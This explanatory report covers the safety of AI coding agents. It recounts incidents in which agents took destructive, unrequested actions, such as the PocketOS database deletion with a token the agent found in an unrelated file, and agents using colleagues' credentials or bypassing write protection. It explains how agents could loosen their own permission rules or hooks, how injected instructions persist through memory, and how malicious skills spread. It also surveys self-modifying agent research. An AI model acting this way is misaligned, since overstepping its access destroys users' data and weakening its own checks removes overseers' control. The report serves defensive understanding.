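Changes to production systems rank above changes to files because the ranking depends on the blast radius, the most damage an agent could do with its access, however unlikely. With production access, an agent could damage the records of thousands of people. Some production changes are easy to reverse, though, and some lost files are irreplaceable. A student who loses the only copy of a thesis is worse off than a shop that shows a wrong date for ten minutes.

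### From commit to deployment

A change to a program's code normally reaches customers in four steps:

1. A commit saves a version of the files in the project's Git history on the programmer's own computer.
2. A push uploads commits to a shared copy of the project, usually on a hosting service such as GitHub. The commits go to a branch, which is a separate line of versions.
3. A merge adds the changes on one branch to another, typically to `main`, which holds the version the team has agreed on.
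4. A deployment installs a version on the servers that customers use.

Production changes only when code is deployed, but many projects deploy automatically whenever `main` changes. In those projects, the merge is the last step that requires a decision. The online shop's site runs from a branch that the agent could push to directly, so a push was enough to change the site.

Production can change even before a merge. GitHub Actions, an automation service, runs scripts called workflows for tasks such as testing a proposed change. GitHub warns that workflows can have access to secrets. If a workflow has the key to the live database and runs the agent's proposed code, that code could alter customers' data.

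An agent with the right credential can also skip all four steps and send a command straight to the live system.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

That happened at PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry dates the event to 24 April 2026. The company's founder, Crane, posted the most detailed account the next day, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

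The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing changes before customers see them.

1. The agent ran into a credential that didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.
2. It needed an access token to do so, and it found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of the company's services.
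3. It sent a single deletion request to Railway's API, the interface through which other programs give Railway instructions. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation.
4. The volume held the production database. According to Crane, Railway stored the volume's backups on the same volume, so they disappeared too.

The deletion took nine seconds. When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. It also listed the rules it had broken, including one against running destructive commands the user hadn't requested. The reply is weak evidence about the cause, because a model can write a plausible explanation that doesn't reflect what led to its choice. The reply does confirm that the rules were only text in the agent's instructions.

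The next morning, people arrived to collect their cars and the rental companies had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Crane and Railway, the two parties directly involved, agree that the missing three months of data were recovered about three days after the deletion. Crane posted on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) records. Only Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says explicitly that the customer has all of its data back. Techzine, however, says that PocketOS couldn't fully recover the data, and *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*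 (Jacobs, 2026) also describes a permanent loss. Both articles match Crane's first post, which he wrote while Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible.

The token allowed far more than either the agent's task or its own intended job required.

| | The staging task | The token's intended job | What the token allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it applied | Staging | Services with custom domains | Everything in the account, including production |
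| Operations | Find and correct a mismatched credential | Add and remove domains | Any operation in Railway's API |
| Deleting stored data | Not needed | Not needed | At once, with no confirmation |

The two sides disagree about whether PocketOS could have avoided this. Crane says Railway offered no way to restrict a token. Abdelwahab says customers could already limit a token to a workspace, a project or an environment such as staging, but concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious.

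Those limits restrict where a token works, but PocketOS also needed to limit what the token could do there. A token that manages the live site's domains has to work in production, so even with those limits it might have been able to delete the production volume. Crane also wants customers to be able to restrict tokens by operation.

### Agent error or too much authority?

Another company lost a database this way before PocketOS did. DAPLab notes that in July 2025 an agent from Replit, which makes tools for building software, deleted a production database despite instructions not to.

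The cause of another incident, at Amazon, is disputed. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report that cites four people familiar with the matter. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, let the company's Kiro agent change a system. Kiro decided to delete and recreate the environment, which interrupted a service for 13 hours. AWS normally requires a second person's approval for such changes, but these engineers didn't need it.

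Amazon blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says the interruption affected one service in one region, and that no customers contacted it about the problem. The service shows customers what they spend on AWS. According to The Decoder, Amazon also said that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that it was a coincidence that AI tools were involved. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

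PocketOS lost its database both because the agent made a bad decision and because the token let that decision take effect. The database would not have been lost if the agent had stopped to ask, or if the token had covered only domains.

Excessive authority is the more useful explanation for preventing the next accident. Nobody can list all the mistakes an agent might make, but an administrator can check a token's permissions before the agent starts, and the server will apply them to every request. This is another argument for least privilege.

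But giving an agent the permissions a script used to have creates a new risk, so Amazon goes too far when it says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. An ordinary deployment script can hold an overly broad token for years without harm because it always runs the same steps. An agent that meets an obstacle looks for a way around it and may use permissions that everyone had forgotten. In Lim and Neo's tests, agents sometimes used a colleague's credential in this way.

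Narrow permissions also can't help when the task itself requires dangerous ones. Suppose the shop's owner wants an agent to move her orders to a new database and delete the old one. The agent needs permission to delete, and no permission system can check whether the agent has copied every order first, so she needs a way to catch or reverse a mistake.

### Separate credentials, delays and backups

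The owner can start by giving the agent its own credential that works only in staging. She also has to keep her other credentials out of its reach, since nobody had meant the agent at PocketOS to use the token that caused the damage.

Railway offers agents a connection that leaves no token on the disk. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent can reach, and the resulting token soon expires. The connection has a fixed set of tools, but an agent could still apply a permitted tool to the wrong service, and if it also has a shell, it could use any other token it finds on the computer. Abdelwahab's claim that the fixed set of tools means an agent can't "go rogue" is therefore too strong.

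A staged release puts a pause between preparing a change and applying it. Railway's dashboard collects changes to a customer's systems and shows the differences, and nothing takes effect until the customer deploys them. npm, a registry of JavaScript packages, has a similar step for publishing. Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* (2026) explains that a maintainer can release a batch of packages with one two-factor approval, which covers only the exact versions on display at that moment. An agent could prepare such a release but couldn't publish it without the second factor. Some companies also give a new version to a small share of customers first, which limits how many people a fault can affect.

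Delayed deletion gives customers time to restore their data when a bad request gets through anyway. Railway already waited 48 hours before erasing volumes deleted through its dashboard, but it immediately erased those deleted through its API. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API and also began to delay the deletion of backups.

The delay doesn't cover every kind of deletion. In a thread on Railway's support forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer asked for the same recovery PocketOS got after a command deleted the contents of their database. Someone replied that the two cases were very different because PocketOS had lost a whole volume. If an agent deletes every order in a database but leaves the volume in place, Railway has no deleted volume to restore.

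For that, the owner needs a backup that the agent's credentials can't delete, preferably with another company. Railway keeps its own off-site copies in case of disasters such as a data centre failure, but a customer can't count on those copies to cover every accident. In a case that didn't involve AI, Google Cloud wiped out the systems of UniSuper, an Australian retirement fund that had relied on Google to keep copies in two regions. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* reports that the fund could restore its services only because it also had a backup with another provider.

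### GitHub's rules for its coding agent

Changes to code usually go through a pull request, a proposal to merge one branch into another that colleagues can read and comment on first. GitHub has built detailed restrictions around this step for Copilot cloud agent, which works on GitHub's servers. If the shop's owner gave it the date bug, the repair would go as follows:

1. The agent starts in a temporary environment with a firewall, which GitHub destroys after the session, according to GitHub's *Application card*.
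2. It gets a new branch and can push only there. It can't run Git's push command itself, and Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections* adds that it can't reach any other repository.
3. Automatic checks look for security flaws, leaked secrets and unsafe packages in the new code. A second AI system, Copilot code review, also comments on it.
4. The changes go into a draft pull request. The agent can't mark the draft as ready for review, approve it or merge it.
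5. Workflows don't run on the new code until someone with write access has reviewed it and clicked a button to start them.
6. A person reviews the pull request and merges it.

GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says that if a repository requires approvals, an approval from the person who asked the agent for the work doesn't count. Otherwise a programmer who isn't allowed to approve her own code could have the agent write it and then approve it herself. GitHub applies the same rule to agents that run on a schedule, treating the person who set up the schedule as the one who asked for the work. A shop owner who works alone would have to find a second reviewer or do without required approvals and be the only check.

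She can make `main` a protected branch, so that GitHub refuses changes that don't meet conditions such as an approval or passing tests. GitHub's servers enforce these conditions, so even an agent with full control of its own environment can't remove them without an administrator's credential. This comes closer to meeting Anderson's tamper-proofing condition than a settings file on the agent's computer does.

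Administrators can loosen several of the rules:

- Since March 2026, they can let workflows run on the agent's code without approval. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) says the default slows down testing. But GitHub warns that without it, unreviewed code may gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets.
- Anyone with write access used to be able to dismiss a review that blocked a merge. The newsletter Main Branch reports that owners can now choose who has this power, but they have to set it up.
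- Since September 2026, Copilot code review can give approvals that count towards the required number. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) says this is off by default. New commits cancel the approval, and administrators can limit it to certain files.

The last option could weaken the rule that a second person must approve a change. GitHub (2026) announced in August that Copilot code review can be set to review pull requests from Copilot cloud agent automatically, and the September announcement doesn't exclude these pull requests from approval. If a repository allowed this, one AI system would approve another's code, although a person would still have to merge it.

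Even the strictest of these settings control only changes that go through the repository. They wouldn't have protected PocketOS, where the agent sent its request directly to the hosting company.

### Can people review all the code?

Pull-request controls depend on someone reading the code, and agents produce a lot of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer asked staff in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

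Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI may not account for all of this increase, since the main estimate of its effect is about 1.5 times and two other methods gave much smaller figures. But the total matters to reviewers regardless of the cause.

| | Before | April 2026 |
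|---|---|---|
| Pull requests in the whole company | Baseline | 3.1 times as many |
| Developers acting as reviewers | Baseline | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The company kept up mainly by moving review to AI tools, and late in the study it began approving some pull requests automatically. People approved about half of all pull requests without comment before and after, so the number of these approvals grew with the volume. The record doesn't show whether reviewers read the pull requests carefully before approving them without comment.

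The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The merge rate is weak evidence about quality, because the reviewers who decide what to merge had changed too. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, are better evidence because they come after the merge, and their share of all pull requests fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature within the next two weeks.

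These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If the AI tools had let through a flood of obviously broken code, developers would probably have had to undo more of it. But a flat revert rate could hide several problems:

- A developer reverts a change only after someone notices a fault, and may write a further fix instead.
- Slow damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain, may not show up for years.
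- The researchers had no data on service failures, so a revert that followed a typing error counts the same as one that followed a day without orders.
- Reverting code doesn't repair the data it has damaged.

The number of failures can also grow while the failure rate stays flat. If 2% of changes need reverting, a company that merges 1,000 changes a month has 20 bad ones, and at 3,100 changes it has 62. At the company in the study, the number of reverts per developer rose by a factor of about 1.4, more slowly than the number of pull requests. Customers experience each failure, so a constant rate at three times the volume gives them worse service.

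AI reviewers can cover the volume, but they miss many issues. In the November 2026 figures that Releasebot reproduces, GitHub's three levels of automated review found 57%, 61% and 67% of real issues. GitHub counts an issue only if a person or agent found it, so issues that everyone missed don't lower these scores.

Adding more reviewers helps less than simple probability suggests. In GitHub's example, if one reviewer has a 60% chance of catching a bug, two independent reviewers would catch it 84% of the time and three 94%. By the same formula, eight would almost never miss it. GitHub's most thorough level uses eight reviewers, from three models, and still finds only 67% of issues. The step that filters out false alarms may explain part of the gap, but the gap also suggests that the reviewers tend to miss the same bugs.

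GitHub tells customers to supplement automated review with careful human review, especially for large or complex changes, but it admitted in its November post that people can't read every line. He and his colleagues recommend deciding in advance which pull requests can go ahead without human review. The shop's owner could let Copilot approve changes to the help pages, and keep payment code, database changes and workflow files for herself and a colleague. She would still need backups and a quick way to return to the previous version, because some faults will get past both Copilot and the human reviewers.

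## When does editing settings, memory or skills amount to self-modification?

An agent modifies itself when it changes a file that the harness will later load as the agent's rules, instructions or abilities, even if it never touches its own source code. In the date example, the agent moved one line in a settings file, and every later session could then push to the live shop without asking.

Without some limit, this definition would cover almost every edit. A misleading comment that the agent leaves in the date function may confuse the next session that reads it, but it is ordinary project content. Settings, memory and skill files matter more because the harness loads them as configuration or gives them to the model as guidance.

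### What the harness loads, and when

The table uses Claude Code's files as examples.

| What the agent edits | When it takes effect | What one changed line can do | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission settings (`settings.json`) | When a session starts, or during one when Claude Code rereads the file | Let the agent push to the live branch without asking | What the agent is permitted to do |
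| Hooks, in the same file | At a set moment, such as before each tool call | Run another program, or skip a permission prompt | What the agent is permitted to do |
| Standing instructions (`CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`) | When a session starts | Lead the agent to skip the tests | What the agent tends to do |
| Memory | An index when a session starts, and detailed notes when the agent looks them up | Make the agent assume that dates put the month first | What the agent tends to do |
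| Saved skills | When the user calls one or the model judges it relevant | Change a step in a job the agent repeats | What the agent tends to do |
| Connections to outside tools (`.mcp.json`) | Usually when a session starts | Give the agent new actions and new text to read | Both |

The location of a settings file determines which people and projects a change affects. Anthropic explains that the file in a project affects everyone who works on that repository, while the one in a user's home directory affects all of that user's projects.

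Hooks are commands that the harness runs at set moments, whatever the model decides. Programmers use them to format code after each edit, for example. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, a hook that runs before a tool call can refuse the call, force a permission prompt or skip the prompt. It can't override "ask" or "deny" rules, so a hook couldn't have bypassed the shop owner's rule about `git push`. But an agent that can add a hook can make a command run in every later session without requesting it as a tool call.

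A line in the standing instructions lasts longer than one in the conversation. When Claude Code shortens a long session, it rereads the project's main `CLAUDE.md` from disk, but an instruction the user only typed in the conversation may disappear. Teams usually share `CLAUDE.md` through Git, so a line that an agent adds on one laptop can reach teammates' agents too.

Memory consists of notes the agent writes for itself. Anthropic lists four kinds: facts about the user, her corrections, the state of ongoing work, and where to find information outside the project. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the memory index, whichever is shorter, into every new conversation. Memory is on by default in local sessions, so Claude Code often changes its own later behaviour as part of ordinary work.

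An outside tool can change even if nobody edits a file on the user's computer. Anthropic warns that the operator of a remote tool can alter what it does at any time after the user has approved it. A tool installed on the user's computer is easier to check, because the user can read its code and keep the same version.

Claude Code also supports mods, add-ons that contain code, and Claude can write them for the user. Anthropic notes that an installed mod can approve some calls that a "deny" rule would otherwise block. Writing one therefore comes close to changing the harness itself.

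### Why permission changes are graver

Suppose the shop's agent writes in its memory, "The owner wants fixes to go live at once." In the next session, it is more likely to try a push. But the "ask" rule still applies, so the owner sees the request and can refuse it.

If the agent instead moves `git push` to the "allow" list, its tendencies stay the same. It may be as careful as before and push at the wrong moment only once a year, but nobody gets a chance to stop it when it does.

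Anderson's first condition for a reference monitor, that the programs it controls can't alter it, explains why editing memory differs from editing permission rules. A bad note in memory produces more bad requests, but the harness still checks each one. A loosened permission rule weakens the check on every later request, whether the request comes from a model's error, a vague instruction or an attacker. The problem is also harder to notice, because users rarely wonder why a permission prompt didn't appear.

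This ranking assumes that there are checks to weaken. An agent in `bypassPermissions` mode faces almost none, so its instructions and memory are much of what restrains it. A false memory can also do a lot of harm even when the agent follows its permission rules. If the shop's agent records that British customers write the month first, it may reintroduce the date bug in session after session. No permission rule would prevent this, because the owner allows the agent to edit the date function.

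Standing instructions can also affect permissions indirectly. In `auto` mode, Anthropic's reviewing model reads `CLAUDE.md` along with the user's messages before it decides whether to allow an action. A line in that file can influence both what the agent attempts and what the reviewing model allows.

### Protected paths

Products guard against permission changes with protected paths, which stay closed to unapproved edits inside a writable area.

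Codex's `workspace-write` mode keeps everything inside `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` read-only. If `.git` is a file that points to a Git directory elsewhere, Codex protects that directory too. When Auto-review handles an agent's request to change one of these locations, the reviewer's policy includes a check for lasting damage to security.

Claude Code has a longer list, which includes:

- Git's files, such as `.git` and `.gitconfig`
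- files that run when the user opens a terminal, such as `.bashrc`
- settings for code editors, such as `.vscode`
- settings for package managers and build tools, such as `.npmrc` and `.cargo`
- Claude Code's own configuration, in `.claude`, `.claude.json` and `.mcp.json`

Most of these aren't the agent's own settings. They are on the list because other programs read them and may run commands from them outside any sandbox that confined the agent.

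The `.git` directory needs protection for two reasons. It holds the saved versions that let a user undo the agent's mistakes, and Anthropic cites accidental corruption of the repository as one reason for its list. It also holds Git's hooks and configuration, which can make Git start other programs the next time the user runs an ordinary Git command. In Codex, an agent in the sandbox needs approval to save a commit because doing so writes to `.git`.

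The list of protected files can't include every file that can cause code to run. A `Makefile` can, for example, but an agent that couldn't edit build commands, tests or scripts would be of little use to a programmer.

Claude Code's permission mode determines what happens when the agent tries to change a protected path. The user decides in Manual and `acceptEdits`, the reviewing model decides in `auto`, and `dontAsk` refuses the change. `bypassPermissions` allows it outright. The only other mode that can do so is `plan`, and only if the user started an interactive terminal session in a way that makes `bypassPermissions` available. In that case, the model is still instructed to plan without editing, but Claude Code doesn't enforce the block on edits, so any change the model attempts to a protected file goes through.

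An "allow" rule in a settings file can't approve these changes in advance, because Claude Code checks for protected paths before it checks such rules. Otherwise an agent that once got an "allow" rule for its own settings could keep rewriting them. The user can still give permission for the rest of a session when a prompt appears. If the user starts Claude Code with `--restricted`, the reviewing model can't approve changes to protected paths.

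These protections have three notable gaps:

- **Scripts.** Unlike Codex's sandbox, Claude Code's list is a check in the harness. Like Anthropic's other rules on editing files, it probably doesn't stop a script that opens the files itself unless the sandbox is on.
- **Unrestricted sessions.** When Anthropic made `auto` the default in August 2026, Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive sessions started in `bypassPermissions`, where the list has no effect. The share may have changed since.
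- **Standing instructions.** A project can keep its `CLAUDE.md` either in the main folder or inside `.claude`. Only the copy inside `.claude` is on a protected path, although both do the same job. The user can add an "ask" rule for edits to the other one.

By November 2026, Claude Code had also exempted the agent's memory notes from protection, except in `--restricted` sessions. It still protected permission settings, and had extended protection to the folder of mods that Claude writes and the local copy of an organisation's rules. This roughly follows the distinction between what an agent tends to do and what it is allowed to do. It is also practical, since users would soon tire of approving every note, but a false note can enter memory without anyone reviewing it.

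### Settings that arrive with a project

An agent's settings can also come from a stranger, because a downloaded project may include a settings file. Claude Code therefore ignores some settings in a project's files. If a project's file sets `bypassPermissions`, the session starts in Manual mode instead. Without this rule, a repository's author could switch off the checks on other people's computers, and an agent that edited the file could switch them off for its own next session.

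Anthropic applies the same caution to minor settings. For example, a project's file can't change the names in the model menu, so a downloaded repository can't mislabel the models.

Claude Code also ignores a project's request for `auto`, but this now protects users less than it used to. Anthropic says that Claude Code then uses its built-in default rather than the mode in the user's own settings file. That default is now `auto` for most interactive sessions. Taken literally, this means a project could still move a user into `auto` when she had chosen Manual for all her work. She can prevent this by choosing the mode when she launches the session, which overrides the other settings. A project can also still start a terminal session in `acceptEdits`, which lets the agent edit and delete files in the project without asking.

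The three flaws that outsiders reported in Claude Code between mid-2025 and January 2026 came from the order of its start-up steps. In the most direct case, it read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder. If the settings contained a hook, its command ran before the user answered. In Anthropic's example, the user had only downloaded the project to review a proposed change.

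Claude Code now waits for the user's answer first. Anthropic advises other developers to be as suspicious of opening a project as they would be of a request from the internet. Published vulnerabilities in other coding assistants could also let an agent change its own approval settings.

Asking the shop's owner whether she trusts her own project solves only part of the problem. Her answer applies to what is in the folder that day and can't cover what an agent writes there next week, so she still needs protected paths.

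### Poisoned memory and copied skills

An instruction that an attacker plants in a web page normally affects only the session in which the agent reads it. If the agent saves that instruction in its memory, the harness loads it again at the start of every session. Anthropic warns that this risk is growing as agents keep more information between sessions, and that products will need better checks on what they load at start-up.

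A poisoned note may also outlast the transcript of the session that produced it. Claude Code deletes session transcripts after a set period but keeps memory files until the user or the agent removes them, so a user who finds a strange note months later may be unable to trace its source.

*EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured how harmful code can spread through an agent's saved skills. In this study, a skill is a program the agent writes and stores in a library, whereas Claude Code's skills are mainly written instructions. The researchers tested models from six companies on 153 real programming problems. For each problem, the agent saw the five most similar skills in the library and could save a new one. The library held 232 harmless skills and eight malicious ones that the researchers planted.

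The agent never ran a planted skill directly, but in 20.3% to 41.8% of the tasks, depending on the model, it copied the harmful code into a new skill and saved it. At the top of that range, the agent wrote 64 malicious skills in addition to the original eight. Nearly all the copies also ran. A filter that looked for the planted skills' names would have missed the copies, because the agent gave them new names.

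In another experiment, the researchers removed the planted skills after the first round and let the agent keep working with a library that increasingly held its own programs. Three of the six models stayed infected. With Qwen3, the share of tasks that produced a malicious skill climbed to 68%. With models from DeepSeek and MiniMax, the infection died out at once. Their skills were so specific to one task that the library didn't offer them for others, while Qwen3 wrote general-purpose skills that kept coming up. For a model like Qwen3, someone has to search the whole library for copies as well as delete the attacker's original files.

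These rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary use. The researchers chose problems that suited tool-writing, asked the agent to write a reusable tool each time, and designed the planted skills to encourage copying. On a broader set of 500 problems, DeepSeek's rate fell from 41.8% to 25.8%. On the original 153, it fell to 11.1% when the planted skills contained the harmful code but nothing to encourage copying, which is still high for an agent that nobody had told to copy anything.

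The best defence the researchers tested was a fixed warning in the agent's system prompt, itself a standing instruction. It cut the rate to at most 6.7%, with no significant loss in completed tasks. They describe it as a soft control whose effect depends on the model, so they also propose a stricter check on which skills can enter the library.

Users could avoid some of these risks by turning off memory and saved skills, but they would then have to repeat the same corrections every session. Standing instructions can also make an agent safer. In Lim and Neo's tests, a ban in the project's context file stopped two of the three models from bypassing write protection.

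However, a person wrote that ban, so the result doesn't show that an agent's own notes are equally useful. Anthropic explains what memory is for but doesn't measure how much it helps. The notes are stored as plain text, so the shop's owner can read them with the `/memory` command and delete any that are wrong. If she never wants the agent to push to the live branch, she should block this with a "deny" rule rather than rely on the agent to remember it.

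## How do agents that rewrite their own source code work?

In a few research systems, the agent can edit its own harness, meaning its tools, its prompts and the code that organises its work. A separate program then tests the new version and determines whether later versions build on it. Editing a settings file or a memory note doesn't change the harness that reads it.

Suppose the shop's agent keeps failing to repair the date function because its editing tool can only replace a whole file, and it damages other functions each time it rewrites the file. An ordinary agent can only try again more carefully, but one that can rewrite its harness can add a tool that replaces one passage at a time, and its later versions will have that tool for every task.

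### From proof to testing

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine. According to the summary in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), it would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change would increase its expected utility, meaning how well it should do on average by a chosen measure of success. It could also rewrite the part of itself that searched for proofs.

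A machine that followed this rule would make only useful changes, as long as the assumptions behind its proofs were true. But most practical changes can't feasibly be proven useful. For example, whether a tool for running tests helps a coding agent depends on the model's training and on the task, so nobody can prove from the code that it will help.

Later researchers replaced the proof with a test, running each new version on a set of tasks and comparing its score with those of earlier versions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) surveys several systems that the Gödel machine inspired, including Gödel Agent, which changes its own code while it runs.

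Testing is practical, but it gives much weaker evidence than a proof. If the old version solves 25 of 50 tasks and the new one solves 30, the difference may be luck. The score also doesn't cover behaviour that the tasks don't test, such as whether the new version deletes files it should leave alone.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine's loop

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) combined testing with an idea from evolution by keeping many variants and letting the more successful ones produce more descendants. They ran the system separately on two benchmarks. SWE-bench uses real problems from open-source Python projects, with hidden tests that check each repair. Polyglot is a set of programming exercises in several languages.

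The system started with one simple coding agent, which had a tool for shell commands and a tool for viewing and overwriting whole files. It then went through 80 rounds of five steps:

1. **Choose a parent.** The archive holds every working agent so far. A formula favours agents with high scores and few children.
2. **Diagnose a failure.** Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code, its log from a task it failed, and the test results. It proposes one improvement to the agent's general coding ability and writes it up as a request to a programmer.
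3. **Edit the code.** The parent carries out the request on its own code. The result is a new agent, its child, and the parent stays in the archive.
4. **Test the child.** The child attempts ten tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, a child that solves over 40% of these and ranks among the two best agents attempts another 140.
5. **Admit or discard it.** The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

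The diagnosing model's input also includes the hidden tests, so it could in principle suggest writing the answers into the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of this.

In one successful edit, which closely resembled the example of the shop's agent, the child replaced the command that overwrites a whole file. The new command replaces a single passage and reports an error if that passage is missing or appears more than once. Many later improvements built on this version. Other edits made the agent attempt a task several times and had a model pick the best attempt.

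### Choosing a parent

The selection formula uses α, the share of tasks each agent solved, and *n*, the number of its children that can still edit code.

- Performance: *s* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5)))
- Novelty: *h* = 1 / (1 + *n*)
- Weight: *w* = *s* × *h*
- Probability of selection: *p* = *w* divided by the sum of all the agents' weights

The value of *s* lies between 0 and 1 and rises most steeply around a score of 50%. Agents with a perfect score aren't eligible. The table gives a worked example with an archive of three invented agents.

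| Agent | Score (α) | Working children (*n*) | *s* | *h* | *w* | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 25% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.269 | 68% |
| C | 20% | 1 | 0.047 | 0.500 | 0.024 | 6% |

Agent A has the best score, but agent B is the most likely to be chosen as the next parent because the system has already tried four edits of A that worked. Without those edits, A's chance would be 63%. Agent C still has a small chance, which matters because a useful edit can lower the score at first. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored below their own parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

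### Results and cost

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The smaller gain on the full set suggests that the system partly selected agents that happened to suit those 50 tasks.

Zhang and colleagues also ran three reduced versions to find out which parts of the method mattered.

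| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the agent with the best score | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version without an archive did worst because one poor edit held back every later agent. When the original agent made all the edits, scores rose at first and then levelled off. On SWE-bench, 51% of the full system's child agents could still edit code, compared with 33% when the original agent made the edits. This fits the idea that a better coding agent is also better at changing its own code.

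One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. A run without self-modification or without the archive cost about $10,000, so the full system's lead may be partly due to higher spending. The SWE-bench result comes from a single run, but three runs on Polyglot gave similar scores, averaging 40.7%.

*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) lists later systems that scored much higher than Zhang and colleagues' system on SWE-bench Verified, the checked subset of SWE-bench that they also drew their tasks from. Live-SWE-agent already scored 70.6% before it began to improve itself and then reached 75.4%. MemCoder reached 77.8%. The systems used different models and sometimes different samples of tasks, so these figures don't rank the methods. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of their full system with its reduced versions is still useful, because all the versions started from the same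 agent.

### Four related systems

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) described a similar system, SICA, at about the same time. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) described an agent that can rewrite the part of itself that plans its edits, and *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) described one that gets more evidence before each edit. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) described a research agent whose changes to itself have to pass a fixed set of checks.

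| System | What the agent can edit | What stays fixed, besides the model | How the system accepts a change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its tools, prompts and workflow | The diagnosis step, parent selection and tests | The child must run and still be able to edit code | 20% to 50% on SWE-bench |
| SICA | Its whole codebase, including the model that oversees it | The scoring formula and the rule for choosing the next editor | Every version enters the archive, but only the best one makes the next edit | 17% to 53% on 50 SWE-bench tasks |
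| Hyperagents | All its code, including the part that plans edits | Parent selection and tests, in the main experiments | The system tests the new version and adds it to the archive | 8% to 27% on Polyglot, and gains outside coding |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Its own code | The three kinds of edit and the rules for choosing agents and tasks | The new version joins a family tree, and its results affect how often the system builds on it | 51% to 93% on Polyglot |
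| Infinity Machine | Its prompts, tools, skills, saved lessons and method of improving them | Scoring, hidden tests, budget and acceptance rules | The change must pass checks on files, performance and cost | The system rejected its only self-written change |

The systems used different models and starting agents, so their scores aren't comparable.

SICA chooses the agent with the highest score to make the next edit. Benchmark performance makes up half of the score, and low cost and speed make up a quarter each. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks at $2 and two minutes per task scores 0.60. One that solves 60% at $6 and four minutes per task scores 0.45, so SICA would choose the less accurate agent.

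SICA's run of 15 rounds cost about $7,000. It solved 44%, 27% and 53% of the SWE-bench tasks in three successive rounds, so the final figure depends partly on which round one picks. Robeyns and colleagues add that a five-minute limit probably held down the early scores, and that much of the first improvement came from faster and cheaper editing. The rise from 17% to 53% is therefore partly due to greater speed.

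Hyperagents address a weakness in the Darwin Gödel Machine. The machine's diagnosis step is fixed and written for coding, on the assumption that getting better at a task also makes an agent better at improving itself. That is plausible for coding, but learning to write better poetry wouldn't teach an agent to edit its own code. A hyperagent combines the part that does the task and the part that plans edits in one program, and it can rewrite both.

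On coding tasks, this brought no clear advantage over the Darwin Gödel Machine. The gains were larger on other tasks. In one, the agent had to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and its score rose from 0% to 71%. It started at 0% because it gave answers in the wrong format, so some of the gain came from learning the right format. But when the original planning code stayed in place, the typical run remained at 0%. A Darwin Gödel Machine that the researchers had adapted to the task by hand reached 59%, which is not statistically significantly different from 71%.

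Some improvements also carried over to new tasks. Agents that had developed on paper review and robotics were better at producing agents that grade mathematics, a task they hadn't seen. They had added, for example, a lasting memory and a record of which changes had helped. Zhang and colleagues (2026) caution that the results don't yet show unlimited or self-accelerating improvement.

The Mendel Gödel Machine looks more closely at why an agent failed. Its edits use three kinds of evidence:

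- one task that the agent failed
- the agent's attempts at two different tasks, at least one of which it failed
- attempts by two agents from different branches of the family tree at the same task

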